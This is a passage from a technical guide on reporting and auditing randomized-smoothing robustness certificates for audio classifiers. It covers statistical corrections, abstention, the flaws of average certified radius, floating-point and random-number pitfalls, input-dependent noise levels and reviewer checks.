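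An author who wants all 5,074 certificates to hold at once with 99.9% probability can divide $\alpha$ by 5,074. This gives a much stronger guarantee and lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from $3.20\sigma$ to $2.96\sigma$.

Certified accuracy needs a separate correction, because a few of the inputs counted as certified may not be. Cohen and colleagues call the uncorrected figure "approximate" certified accuracy. If CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius above $r$ for $Y$ of $m$ test inputs, they prove that the true certified accuracy is at least

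$$\frac{Y/m-\alpha-\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{where } \beta = \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}},$$

with probability at least $1-\rho$ over the noise draws. For a Speech Commands run at 92.25%, with $\rho = 0.001$, the corrected figure is 92.03%. For one ESC-50 fold of 400 clips, 68.70% becomes 67.50%, and with only 100 test inputs the correction is about 3.5 points. Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their own results because it is small when $\alpha$ is small. That is reasonable for thousands of inputs, but a study with a hundred should include it.

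### Abstention in the deployed system

CERTIFY can run once, before deployment, but a deployed system has to take a new vote on every recording it receives, usually with far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues provide a second procedure, PREDICT, for this. It compares the counts of the two leading classes and abstains if chance could plausibly explain the lead. With 100 copies, $\alpha = 0.001$ and votes for only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes for PREDICT to return it. PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most $\alpha$.

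The number of copies determines how often it abstains. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, PREDICT gave these results:

| Copies per prediction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most abstentions at 100 copies were on images the smoothed classifier would have misclassified anyway, so the small budget reduced accuracy only slightly.

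Under attack, abstention is a bigger problem. A perturbation just inside the certified radius cannot change the majority, but it may reduce the winning share to slightly above one half, and PREDICT then abstains most of the time. An intruder who only wants to keep a pump monitor from raising an alarm could be satisfied with that. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a wider margin instead. By the worst-case formula behind the theorem, the winning class keeps at least a share $q$ of the votes for every perturbation up to

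$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

Keeping 80% of the votes, which is enough for 100 copies to return an answer almost every time, reduces the radius by $0.84\sigma$. The maximum radius at 10,000 copies then falls from $3.20\sigma$ to $2.36\sigma$. A report should state how many copies the deployed system uses, how often it abstained on clean test inputs, and whether the radius allows for abstention under attack.

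### Curves, medians and averages

The most informative summary is the certified accuracy curve, which gives certified accuracy at every radius $r$. You can read the other common summaries from it. Positive-radius accuracy is the height of the curve at its left end. If misclassified and uncertified inputs count as radius zero, the median radius is where the curve falls through 50%, and the mean, called the average certified radius (ACR), is the area under the curve.

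With 10,000 copies, about 5,160 votes are enough for an input to count towards positive-radius accuracy, but they certify a radius of only about $0.001\sigma$, less than a two-thousandth of the ceiling. The median, by contrast, is at the ceiling in the Park study, so it does not distinguish one dataset from another. A table of certified accuracy at five or six radii, including zero and one just below the ceiling, avoids both problems and takes up little more space.

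### The case against the average certified radius

Average certified radius (ACR) has been the standard way to rank training methods for smoothing. Sun, Mao and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that researchers should stop using it. They surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that used CERTIFY and proposed general-purpose methods. Ten claimed the best results to date, and seven of those based the claim on ACR alone, although their methods were not better at every radius.

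Their first argument concerns a trivial classifier that gives every input the same label. Its votes are always unanimous, so every input that really has that label gets the ceiling radius. The ceiling, and therefore the classifier's ACR, grows without limit as the number of copies increases, but in practice extremely slowly. With ten equally common classes and 100,000 copies, its ACR is only $0.38\sigma$, and reaching $1\sigma$ would take about $10^{24}$ copies.

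With two classes, the effect appears at ordinary budgets. Sun and colleagues compare the trivial classifier with one that gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The table shows both classifiers' ACRs at $\sigma = 1$, with the last row calculated in the same way.

| Copies | Same label for everything | 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
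| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking reverses twice between 50 and 200 copies, although neither classifier changes. Those gaps are tiny. The last row shows a more serious problem, because at the usual budget a classifier that is useless on half the data has the higher ACR by a wide margin. This happens because the radius rises steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Near $p_A = 0.5$, the radius grows by about 2.5σ times any small increase in $p_A$. Near the ceiling for 100,000 copies, it grows about 1,400 times as fast. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input improves ACR as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

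To test whether this bias matters for real networks, Sun and colleagues tried to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. They started with ordinary Gaussian-noise training, but partway through they discarded the training images that the network usually got wrong under noise, and then showed it the easiest images more often. They also searched for noise of the usual length that would still fool the network on those images. The next table compares the result on CIFAR-10, at $\sigma = 0.5$, with plain noise training and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR.

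| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

They matched the results of years of research by discarding a fifth of the training images, among other changes. Their network has the highest ACR of the three and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. The earlier methods in their comparison were also less accurate at radius 0 than plain noise training, with 60.6% to 65.3% against 68.7%.

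The results don't show that raising ACR always lowers accuracy on hard inputs. At $\sigma = 0.25$, discarding hard images without the other two changes raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515, improved certified accuracy at every larger radius Sun and colleagues list below the ceiling, and left accuracy at radius 0 almost the same (81.2% against 81.3%). Searching for difficult noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress. Their network is a better choice than one trained with plain noise for someone who needs a radius of 1.5, but not for someone who needs 0.1. Readers can see this difference in the certified accuracy curve but not in ACR.

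### Publishing the distribution of $p_A$

A certified accuracy curve still depends on $n$ and $\alpha$. To allow comparisons across budgets, Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of $p_A$, estimated with many noisy copies, such as 100,000. Here $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. For each value $p$, the distribution gives the fraction of test inputs whose $p_A$ is at least $p$.

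A reader can use the published distribution of $p_A$ to calculate certified accuracy for any other budget without running the network. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies of each image, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the application needs a radius of 0.5. The reader calculates that the smallest $p_A$ that would certify this radius is 0.81. For the network trained on easy images, 31.6% of the test images reach 0.81, so that is the expected certified accuracy. The method treats the estimated distribution as exact and gives an average over noise draws, so a real run would differ slightly.

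One network is better than another at every budget if a larger fraction of its inputs reaches $p$ for every $p$ from 0.5 to 1. Often neither network is better at every budget. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the network with the highest ACR was the worst of the seven tested for every $p$ below 0.75.

CERTIFY already counts the votes, so publishing them takes no extra computation. The simplest format is a file with one row per test input, giving its identifier, true label, guessed class and the number of votes for that class. Anyone can then recompute the radii, the curve and the share at the ceiling. The vote counts would not fix the Park study's medians, however, because when 10,000 copies agree, the true $p_A$ could be 0.9995 or 0.9999999, and only more copies or stronger noise can separate the two.

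### Choosing σ without using the test set

Small noise levels give high certified accuracy at small radii, and large noise levels do better at large radii. When the budget is fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. They argue that a user chooses a radius first and then builds the best system for it. This approach suits comparisons of training methods, but it carries two risks.

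The combined curve may describe no system that anyone can deploy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, and 12% at a radius of 3.0 with $\sigma = 1.00$, but these results come from different networks. The network with $\sigma = 1.00$ certifies only 38% at a radius of 0.5, and the one with $\sigma = 0.25$ certifies nothing at 3.0.

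Choosing the best of several results on the test set also inflates the reported accuracy, because the highest of several noisy figures is partly luck. If four noise levels were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently, the highest would on average be about one standard deviation too high. The four Speech Commands accuracies in the Park study range from 92.10% to 92.65%, each with a reported spread of about half a point, so choosing the 92.65% would mostly mean selecting by chance. Park and colleagues avoid this by publishing all four.

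An author can avoid both risks by taking the radius from the threat, choosing $\sigma$ on separate validation data and certifying the test set once at that $\sigma$. On ESC-50, one of the four training folds could serve as validation data. If the report also includes the combined curve, it should label each point with its noise level. (Choosing a different $\sigma$ for each input is another matter and needs its own proof.)

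### Test subsets, seeds and intervals

Certification is slow, so many studies certify only part of the test set. Cohen and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10 but only 500 ImageNet images. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 49% has a 95% interval of about 45% to 53%, from the choice of images alone. For 92.25% on 5,074 clips, the interval is about 0.7 points either way. The correction for false certificates does not cover this uncertainty, which would remain even if every certificate from CERTIFY were correct. A report should state how many inputs were certified and how they were selected, and preferably list them so that others can certify the same ones.

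Retraining the network changes the results too. Sun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks three times at each noise level. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the mean ACR was 0.5613, with a standard deviation of 0.0022. Their main table reports 0.564, which is above the 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the mean is slightly below it. At $\sigma = 1.0$ their mean was 0.8434 against 0.815 for CAT-RS, a lead far larger than the variation between runs.

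Park and colleagues give a ± value for each accuracy but do not define it. Each ESC-50 figure is an average of 15 runs. If ±2.95 is the standard deviation of those runs, the standard error of their average is about 0.8 points, assuming the runs are independent. If ±2.95 is itself the standard error, the uncertainty is almost four times larger. Authors should state which of the two they are reporting. They should also give the figures for the network that will be used, because a certificate applies to one trained network and an average over seeds describes the training method.

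### Faster estimators and what they guarantee

Several recent methods reduce the number of passes through the network. Some keep the guarantee for each input and others replace it with something weaker, although papers may report a "certified accuracy" for all of them. The table summarises the cases discussed here.

| Method | What the stated error rate limits | Network passes per input |
|---|---|---|
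| CERTIFY | A false certificate for each input | 10,100 in the Park study |
| Confidence sequence | A false certificate for each input, at a radius fixed in advance | About 500 to 2,200 on average in CIFAR-10 tests |
| Laplace bridge | Sampling error in an approximate model of the votes | 1, plus derivatives |
| Proxy certificate | False approvals on average over future inputs | 51, including the label |

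*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) keeps the full guarantee by using a confidence sequence, which gives a bound after every copy. All the bounds hold together with probability $1-\alpha$, so a researcher can check the votes repeatedly and stop as soon as the result looks good. Ordinary bounds don't allow this, because each check is another chance of error.

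One way to construct it uses imaginary bets. For every possible value of $p_A$, a gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if that value were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so the certifier rules out a value when its gambler reaches that multiple. On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive scheme, which divides $\alpha$ among a few increasingly large samples, needed 1,976 and 4,623. The output is a yes or no at the chosen radius, so the report has to state that radius and cannot give a median radius.

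Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound. The ordinary bound is too cautious when $p_A$ is close to 1, which contributes to the sharp drop at the end of certified accuracy curves. The improved version uses a random number $w$ between 0 and 1 to make the error rate exactly $\alpha$. After a unanimous vote, the bound becomes $(\alpha/w)^{1/n}$. With 10,000 copies and $w = 0.5$, the radius is $3.23\sigma$ instead of $3.20\sigma$. If $w$ is below $\alpha$, the bound reaches 1 and the radius is infinite. The procedure is still valid, but only if the author draws $w$ once per input and keeps the result. A report that uses this bound should name it, because its radii can exceed the usual maximum.

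The Laplace-bridge method of Lin and colleagues runs the network once on the clean input and approximates how noise would change its outputs. It then draws its samples from that approximation, which takes very little time. The confidence bound covers the error from this sampling but not the difference between the approximation and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that this difference shrinks as the outputs vary less, but their limit on the difference contains an unspecified constant, and the radius formula doesn't account for the difference.

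Their own results suggest the difference is large. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, with networks trained without noise, they report 83.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. Ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise reached 4.8% at that radius, and its vote was correct for only 8.4% of images even at radius 0. Direct sampling measures the votes, so if the two networks are the same, the 83.4% cannot be the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier. An author should not put such a figure in the same column as results from CERTIFY. The approximation also saves only a modest amount of time compared with the betting method, which keeps the guarantee. In the same tests, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.8 seconds with CERTIFY, 1.2 with the betting method and 0.7 with the approximation.

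*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* acknowledges that its proxy certificates give no guarantee for each input. The system adds noise to an input once and approves it if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by running the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled examples, so that, averaged over future inputs, at most 5% are approved even though a perturbation within the radius changes their label. The paper also calls this 5% $\alpha$, but it means something different from the $\alpha$ in CERTIFY. In a test set the size of Speech Commands, it would allow about 254 false approvals on average, compared with five under CERTIFY at $\alpha = 0.001$.

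On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the proxy certified 48.5% of images correctly, against 56.1% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 passes. The gap widened at a radius of 0.5, to 28.0% against 47.6%. The system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This reduced the average number of passes at a radius of 0.14 from 2,000 to 829, but the 5% error allowance still applies to the inputs that the proxy accepts.

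The 5% limit applies to the average error rate, so the rate for a rare class may be higher. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not control which clean inputs the system receives. It may be acceptable for screening a large archive of recordings, but it would be a poor basis for a pump monitor if the intruder can choose which type of failure to conceal, because the error rate for that type may exceed 5%.

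## Check the arithmetic, random numbers and noise rule

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, independent Gaussian noise and one noise level for every input. Programs round their numbers and draw their noise from a random number generator, and some also choose a separate noise level for each input. An author needs to explain how the program handles each of these, because an error in any of them can make a radius false without visible sign.

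### How rounding can produce a false certificate

Neural networks usually run in single precision, a floating-point format that keeps about seven significant digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a classifier that exploits the rounding. Its input is a single number $x$, and it returns 1 if

$$(x - a) + a = x, \qquad a = 210/255 \approx 0.82,$$

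and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, so the classifier always returns 1. On a computer, the answer depends on the last digits of $x$. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits, with $a = 0.824$ and a noise draw of 0.0127.

1. Adding the noise to $a$ gives 0.8367, which the machine rounds to 0.837. Subtracting $a$ leaves 0.013, and adding it back gives 0.837 again. The classifier returns 1.
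2. Adding the same noise to 0 gives 0.0127, which needs no rounding. Subtracting $a$ gives −0.8113, which the machine rounds to −0.811, and adding $a$ back gives 0.013 instead of 0.0127. The classifier returns 0.

The last digits of a noisy copy therefore reveal which clean input it came from. The proof of the theorem relies on neighbouring inputs having overlapping clouds of noisy copies, and the rounding separates the clouds. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 copies, the classifier returned 1 for practically every noisy copy of $a$, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around $a$, although the label changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away. (Voráček and Hein used a simple, cautious confidence bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound would certify 1.9.)

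The problem is worse for images, because every pixel gives a little more evidence about the clean input. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use this trick to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

Voráček and Hein found no sign that ordinary networks behave this way. For every network they tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the standard procedure and their corrected one gave certified accuracies within one percentage point, or five images, of each other. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reported rounding attacks on smoothed classifiers that succeeded on up to 21% of handwritten digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result, and they point out that the attack tried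 many candidates and that a changed majority in a limited sample counted as a success, so some of the successes could be sampling luck.

### A sound procedure and its cost

The remedy works for quantised inputs, meaning inputs whose values lie on a fixed grid, such as the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. The program never adds a Gaussian number to the input. It does the following instead:

1. It calculates, to high precision, the probability that Gaussian noise rounded to the grid equals each possible number of steps, and stores the results in a table.
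2. For each pixel, it draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding number of steps.
3. It adds those steps to the pixel and limits the result to a wide fixed range.

Every noisy copy now lies on the same grid, whatever the clean input was, so the last digits carry no information about it. The rounding counts as a post-noise transformation. In the example above, this procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

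The table gives the certification time per image. CIFAR-10 used 100,000 copies and ImageNet 10,000.

| Images | Standard procedure | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise removes almost all the extra computation, and each certificate still holds with its stated probability. But one unlucky set of noise samples could produce many false certificates at once. The correction that Cohen and colleagues apply to certified accuracy assumes independent failures, so it is no longer valid. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of test inputs is still valid because it does not require independence.

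### 16-bit and rescaled audio

The same procedure applies to 16-bit recordings, whose stored samples are integers, if the system uses one constant gain for every recording. The program adds the noise to the integers, then applies the gain as part of the post-noise transformation. With a gain of 20, a noise level of 0.0025 after the gain equals about 4.1 integer steps before it. A 64-bit draw practically never lands more than about nine standard deviations from zero, so the table needs only about 75 entries.

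RMS normalisation gives each recording its own gain, so the samples of different clips no longer share a grid. Voráček and Hein suggest two ways to handle such real-valued inputs. The program can calculate the probabilities separately for every sample, which is exact but slow. Or it can round the clip to a common grid before adding the noise, certify the rounded clip, and subtract the rounding distance from the radius.

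The second way needs a fine grid. For a one-second clip, rounding to steps of 1/32,768 can move the clip by 0.0019, almost a quarter of the 0.008 radius that Park and colleagues certify at their lowest noise level. Steps of one millionth reduce this to less than 1% of the radius and need a table of about 45,000 entries. If the deployed system also rounds each incoming recording, the author has to subtract the rounding distance twice, once for the clean clip and once for the attacked one.

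Half precision, which many systems use for speed, can round away the noise. Between 4 and 8, half-precision numbers are about 0.0039 apart, and a clip with an RMS level of 1 can easily have peaks in that range. If the program adds noise with $\sigma = 0.0025$ to such a sample in half precision, more than half of the draws leave it unchanged. An author who runs the network in half precision should at least add the noise in single precision, and should report both precisions.

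### Random number generators

Computers produce random numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that someone who can tamper with the random number generator can falsify certified radii. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the largest increase for a single image was 81-fold, although most radii grew by less than a tenth or shrank. The tampering was hard to detect because the smoothed classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, also missed it when run with default settings.

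Those tests examine the raw random bits, which matter most in cryptography, but smoothing depends on the shape of the Gaussian noise that the software makes from them. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing the Gaussian draws, with several tests and about 100,000 draws, because no single test caught every manipulation. A reviewer should ask for these tests when the noise comes from the classifier's supplier or a cloud service. Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness.

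In honest work, mistakes with seeds are probably a more common problem than tampering:

- If the program resets the seed before each round of sampling, the $n_0$ copies that chose the class reappear among the $n$ copies that estimate its probability, and the two samples are no longer independent.
- If ten parallel processes start from the same seed, 10,000 copies contain only 1,000 different ones. The votes then support a radius of at most $2.46\sigma$, but the program can report $3.20\sigma$.
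- If the network trained on the same noise draws, it may have learned to handle those draws better than new ones.
- If the author tries several seeds and keeps the best result, the error rate $\alpha$ no longer holds.

The votes must also not influence each other. Some networks contain batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales each input using the other inputs processed with it. Leaving this mode on during certification lets the noisy copies affect each other's labels.

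A report should give the following details:

- **Generator:** its name, the library and version, and the hardware. "The default" is not enough, because NumPy uses one called PCG64 and PyTorch uses Philox on graphics processors.
- **Seed policy:** the seeds, when the program sets them, how parallel processes get different noise, and whether different inputs share noise.
- **Precision:** the number format of the input, the noise and the network, and any conversion between them.

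### Why the formula needs a constant σ

Cohen and colleagues specify that $\sigma$ "does not change with the input x". Their proof assumes that an attack shifts the center of the noise distribution without changing its shape. A clip far from any class boundary can tolerate more noise than one close to it, so an author might certify each test clip at several noise levels and keep the largest radius. But the deployed system would apply the same rule to an attacked clip and could choose a different $\sigma$. The width of the noise distribution would then change too, and the proof would not apply.

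In high dimensions, a small change in the noise level can break the guarantee. Suppose the rule gives a one-second clip $\sigma = 0.02$ and a slightly perturbed version $\sigma = 0.019$. With 16,000 samples, the length of the noise is nearly the same in every draw, about 2.53 at the first level and 2.40 at the second. Suppose also that the base classifier returns $A$ for anything more than 2.47 from the clean clip and $B$ for everything else. It then labels almost all noisy copies of the clean clip $A$ and almost all noisy copies of the perturbed clip $B$. The standard formula certifies a radius of 0.064 from 10,000 noisy copies of the clean clip, but the smoothed classifier's label changes wherever the rule switches to 0.019, perhaps at a distance of only 0.001.

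Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far $\sigma$ can fall from one input to another before no certificate is possible at any distance. With $p_A = 0.999$, $\sigma$ at the second input must be at least 95.3% of its value at the first for CIFAR-10 images and 99.4% for ImageNet. For a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, their formula gives a minimum of 97.9% for a one-second clip at 16 kHz and 99.0% for a five-second clip. They also found that three earlier papers optimised $\sigma$ for each test input and then used the standard formula, so the published certificates were invalid.

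Audio researchers can make this mistake because audio software often adds noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, so the noise level depends on the loudness of each clip. Within the radii of the Park study, the loudness can change by only about 0.05%, so the error in the radius would be tiny, but the standard theorem does not cover this case. Normalising each clip before adding noise with a constant $\sigma$ avoids the problem, because the certified vector is then the normalised waveform.

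### Valid ways to vary σ

Súkeník and colleagues let $\sigma$ change slowly. They require

$$\left|\ln\sigma(x) - \ln\sigma(y)\right| \le r\,\lVert x-y\rVert_2$$

for every pair of inputs, which limits the noise level at distance $R$ to between $\sigma e^{-rR}$ and $\sigma e^{rR}$. The certified radius is the largest $R$ at which the winning class keeps its majority at both extremes, even for the worst possible base classifier. It can never exceed the standard radius for the same $\sigma$ and $p_A$. On CIFAR-10 they used $r = 0.01$, so $\sigma$ could change by only about 1% over a distance of 1. The method did better than a constant $\sigma$ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, and generally worse at 0.50.

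Other researchers divide the input space into regions, each with a constant $\sigma$, and store each region as new inputs arrive. The certificates are valid, but the classifier depends on the order of the inputs. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a camera that controls entry to a building. It would have to keep its stored regions for as long as it was in use, because restarting it would create a different classifier that the old certificates do not cover.

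Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the stored regions by using two smoothed classifiers. The first has a constant noise level and chooses $\sigma$ from a short list. CERTIFY gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which this choice cannot change. The second classifier uses the chosen $\sigma$ to label the input and has its own radius $R_c$. The final radius is

$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

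Inside this radius, $\sigma$ is constant, so the ordinary theorem applies. If the choice of $\sigma$ is certified to a radius of 0.03 and the label to 0.05, the certified radius is 0.03.

The error rates of the two certificates add up, so each gets half of $\alpha$. With 10,000 copies and a total $\alpha$ of 0.001, the split lowers the radius ceiling only from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.17\sigma$. The extra classifier increases computation by about 60%. An earlier version of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists the CIFAR-10 noise levels as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At radii from 0.5 to 1.0, certified accuracy was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary $\sigma$.

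*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) combines several smoothed classifiers, each with its own constant $\sigma$. If one abstains, the next one is used. A certificate for the combination has to show that the classifiers that abstained on the clean input would also abstain on every perturbed input, since otherwise a different classifier could make the prediction.

A report should state whether $\sigma$ is the same for every input. If it varies, the report should give the rule for choosing it, the theorem that justifies the radius, and the frequency of each noise level. The report should also state how $\alpha$ is divided and whether the system stores anything between inputs. For the dual method, publishing $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$ separately shows which one limits the result.

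### Tests for a reviewer

**Recomputing the radii** requires only the vote counts, $n$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$. If 9,990 of 10,000 copies agree, with $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the correct radius is about 0.056. A program that used the observed share of 0.999 instead of its lower confidence bound would report 0.062, and after a unanimous vote it would report an infinite radius.

**Comparing the largest radius with the ceiling can reveal errors.** A radius above the ceiling means an error or a different confidence bound, such as the randomised one that Voráček proposed. If every radius is far too small, the program may have used the variance instead of the standard deviation. At $\sigma = 0.02$, this lowers the ceiling from 0.064 to 0.0013.

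The first two tests cannot detect a program that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0004 but calculates the radius with $\sigma = 0.02$, which makes every radius 50 times too large. The reviewer can find this error by subtracting the clean clip from a few noisy copies, before any clipping, and measuring the standard deviation of the differences. For a one-second clip, it should be within about 2% of $\sigma$. Comparing the copies also reveals duplicated noise.

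**Certify a linear classifier.** For the two-class classifier $f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w^\top x + b)$, Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing changes no labels and that the exact radius is the distance to the boundary:

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

The reviewer replaces the network with this classifier, switches off any transformation applied after the noise, and chooses an input at a known distance. The next table gives typical results for $\sigma = 0.02$, 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$.

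| True radius | Expected share of votes | Typical certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 97.7% | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | practically 100% | 0.064 (the ceiling) |

In 1,000 runs at a true radius of 0.04, with new noise each time, at most about one result should exceed 0.04. More than five would be strong evidence of an error.

Rounding also affects the "true" radius. Jin and colleagues found label changes inside the computed radius for about half of their random linear classifiers. The share fell to about 5% when they also allowed for rounding in the length of the perturbation. These errors can be as small as the 13th decimal place, far below the sampling error in this test, but subtracting a small safety margin does not always give an exact guarantee. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation. Their attacks on these classifiers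 failed when it was used.

**A reviewer can test for the floating-point problem with the classifier of Voráček and Hein**, if every step uses the same precision. A linear classifier cannot reveal the problem because its output does not depend on the last digits of its input. At $x = 210/255$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, any certified radius above 0.82 is false. A program that returns 1.9 uses ordinary floating-point noise, and its certificates depend on the assumption that the network's predictions do not depend on the rounding.

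## Fill in the full record and audit published audio results

The four-part record of Park and colleagues covers the certified vector, the noise, any transformation after the noise, and the reporting scale. A reader who wants to check a radius or compare it with another paper's needs more, so the table sets out a fuller record.

| Field | What to give | Required | In the four-part record? | Reason for the addition |
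|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed classifier | The trained network and the rule that turns its noisy outputs into one answer | Always | Partly | A vote and an average have different guarantees |
| Certified vector | Every operation from the recording to the vector, in order | Always | Yes | – |
| Rate, length, padding | Sampling rate, number of samples, position of any padding | If the input is a recording | Partly | They fix the dimension |
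| Noise | Distribution, σ as a standard deviation, location, and the rule for σ if it varies | Always | Partly | The standard formula needs a constant σ |
| Attacker | Where the change enters, and the norm that limits it | Always | Partly | The noise does not reveal the norm |
| Gain policy | Target level, how and when the software measures it, and the rule after deployment | If the software sets a level | Partly | A deployed system never receives the clean clip |
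| Post-noise transformation | Every operation in order, or "none" | Always | Yes | – |
| Raw radius | Value, units and dimension | Always | Partly | Rescaling changes the number |
| Signal-relative radius | Value and formula | If the vector is a signal | Partly | Papers use decibels for several ratios |
| Sampling | $n_0$, $n$, $\alpha$ and the share of abstentions | If the certifier samples | No | The budget limits the radius |
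| Share at the ceiling | Share of inputs with the largest possible radius | If the certifier samples | No | It separates the network's limit from the budget's |
| Arithmetic and generator | Number formats, random number generator, seeds | If the certifier samples | No | Errors here can make a radius false |
| Test inputs | Number, selection, and a file of results for each input | Always | No | Others can recompute the figures |

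If a field does not apply, the author should write "not applicable", because a reader cannot tell whether an empty field means "none" or "forgotten".

### The record for one published result

The next table fills in the record for the Speech Commands result of Park and colleagues with a fixed gain and $\sigma = 0.02$.

| Field | Stated | Inferred | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed classifier | Majority vote of a log-mel network, 12 classes, three training seeds | – | The trained weights |
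| Certified vector | Mono waveform after resampling, cropping or padding, and gain | – | Whether padding comes before or after the gain (the paper gives both orders) |
| Rate, length, padding | 16 kHz, one second, padded with zeros | 16,000 samples | Position of the zeros |
| Noise | Gaussian, σ = 0.02, on the normalised waveform | – | – |
| Attacker | Any change inside an $\ell_2$ ball | The change enters after the gain | – |
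| Gain policy | RMS gain, computed once from the clean clip | Target level of 1 | The rule after deployment |
| Post-noise transformation | None | – | – |
| Raw radius | Median 0.063972 | Units of the normalised waveform | Which clips the median covers |
| Signal-relative radius | Median 65.92 dB, with formula | – | – |
| Sampling | $n_0 = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.001$ | At most 7.9% abstentions | The actual share |
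| Share at the ceiling | – | At least 46% of clips | The actual share |
| Arithmetic and generator | Training in mixed precision with bfloat16 | Noise added in single precision | Precision of the network during certification, generator, noise seeds |
| Test inputs | 5,074 clips, 92.10% correct with a positive radius | Each of the three networks certified all 5,074 | Results for each clip |

Certification probably covered all 5,074 clips for each network. The paper's wording, "5,074 test clips over three seeds", could also mean a total across the seeds, but 5,074 is not divisible by three.

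Adding the noise in bfloat16, the format used in training, would round away much of it on loud samples, because bfloat16 is even coarser than half precision. The published distortion score for untransformed noise rules this out, at least for that test. The score is $6.49\times10^{-8}$, which is about the error from single-precision addition, and bfloat16 would give a far larger one. The network itself may still have run in bfloat16, which is not a problem if the deployed system does the same.

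A file of vote counts for each clip would fill several of these gaps, and the rest would take a few sentences.

### Three earlier papers

Three earlier papers applied randomized smoothing to speech. Olivier and Raj transcribe sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. Wu and colleagues classify spoken digits with AudioPure, which denoises each noisy copy. Korzh and colleagues identify which of 1,118 enrolled people is speaking. All three link to public code, which may supply some details missing from the papers.

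| Field | Transcription (2021) | Spoken digits (2023) | Speaker identification (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed answer | More than half of the noisy transcriptions stay close to a given sentence | Majority vote over ten digits | Speaker whose reference is nearest to the average output |
| Certified vector | Waveform | Waveform | Waveform |
| Rate, length, padding | Varying length, rate missing | 16,000 samples (inferred) | 16 kHz, three seconds, 48,000 samples |
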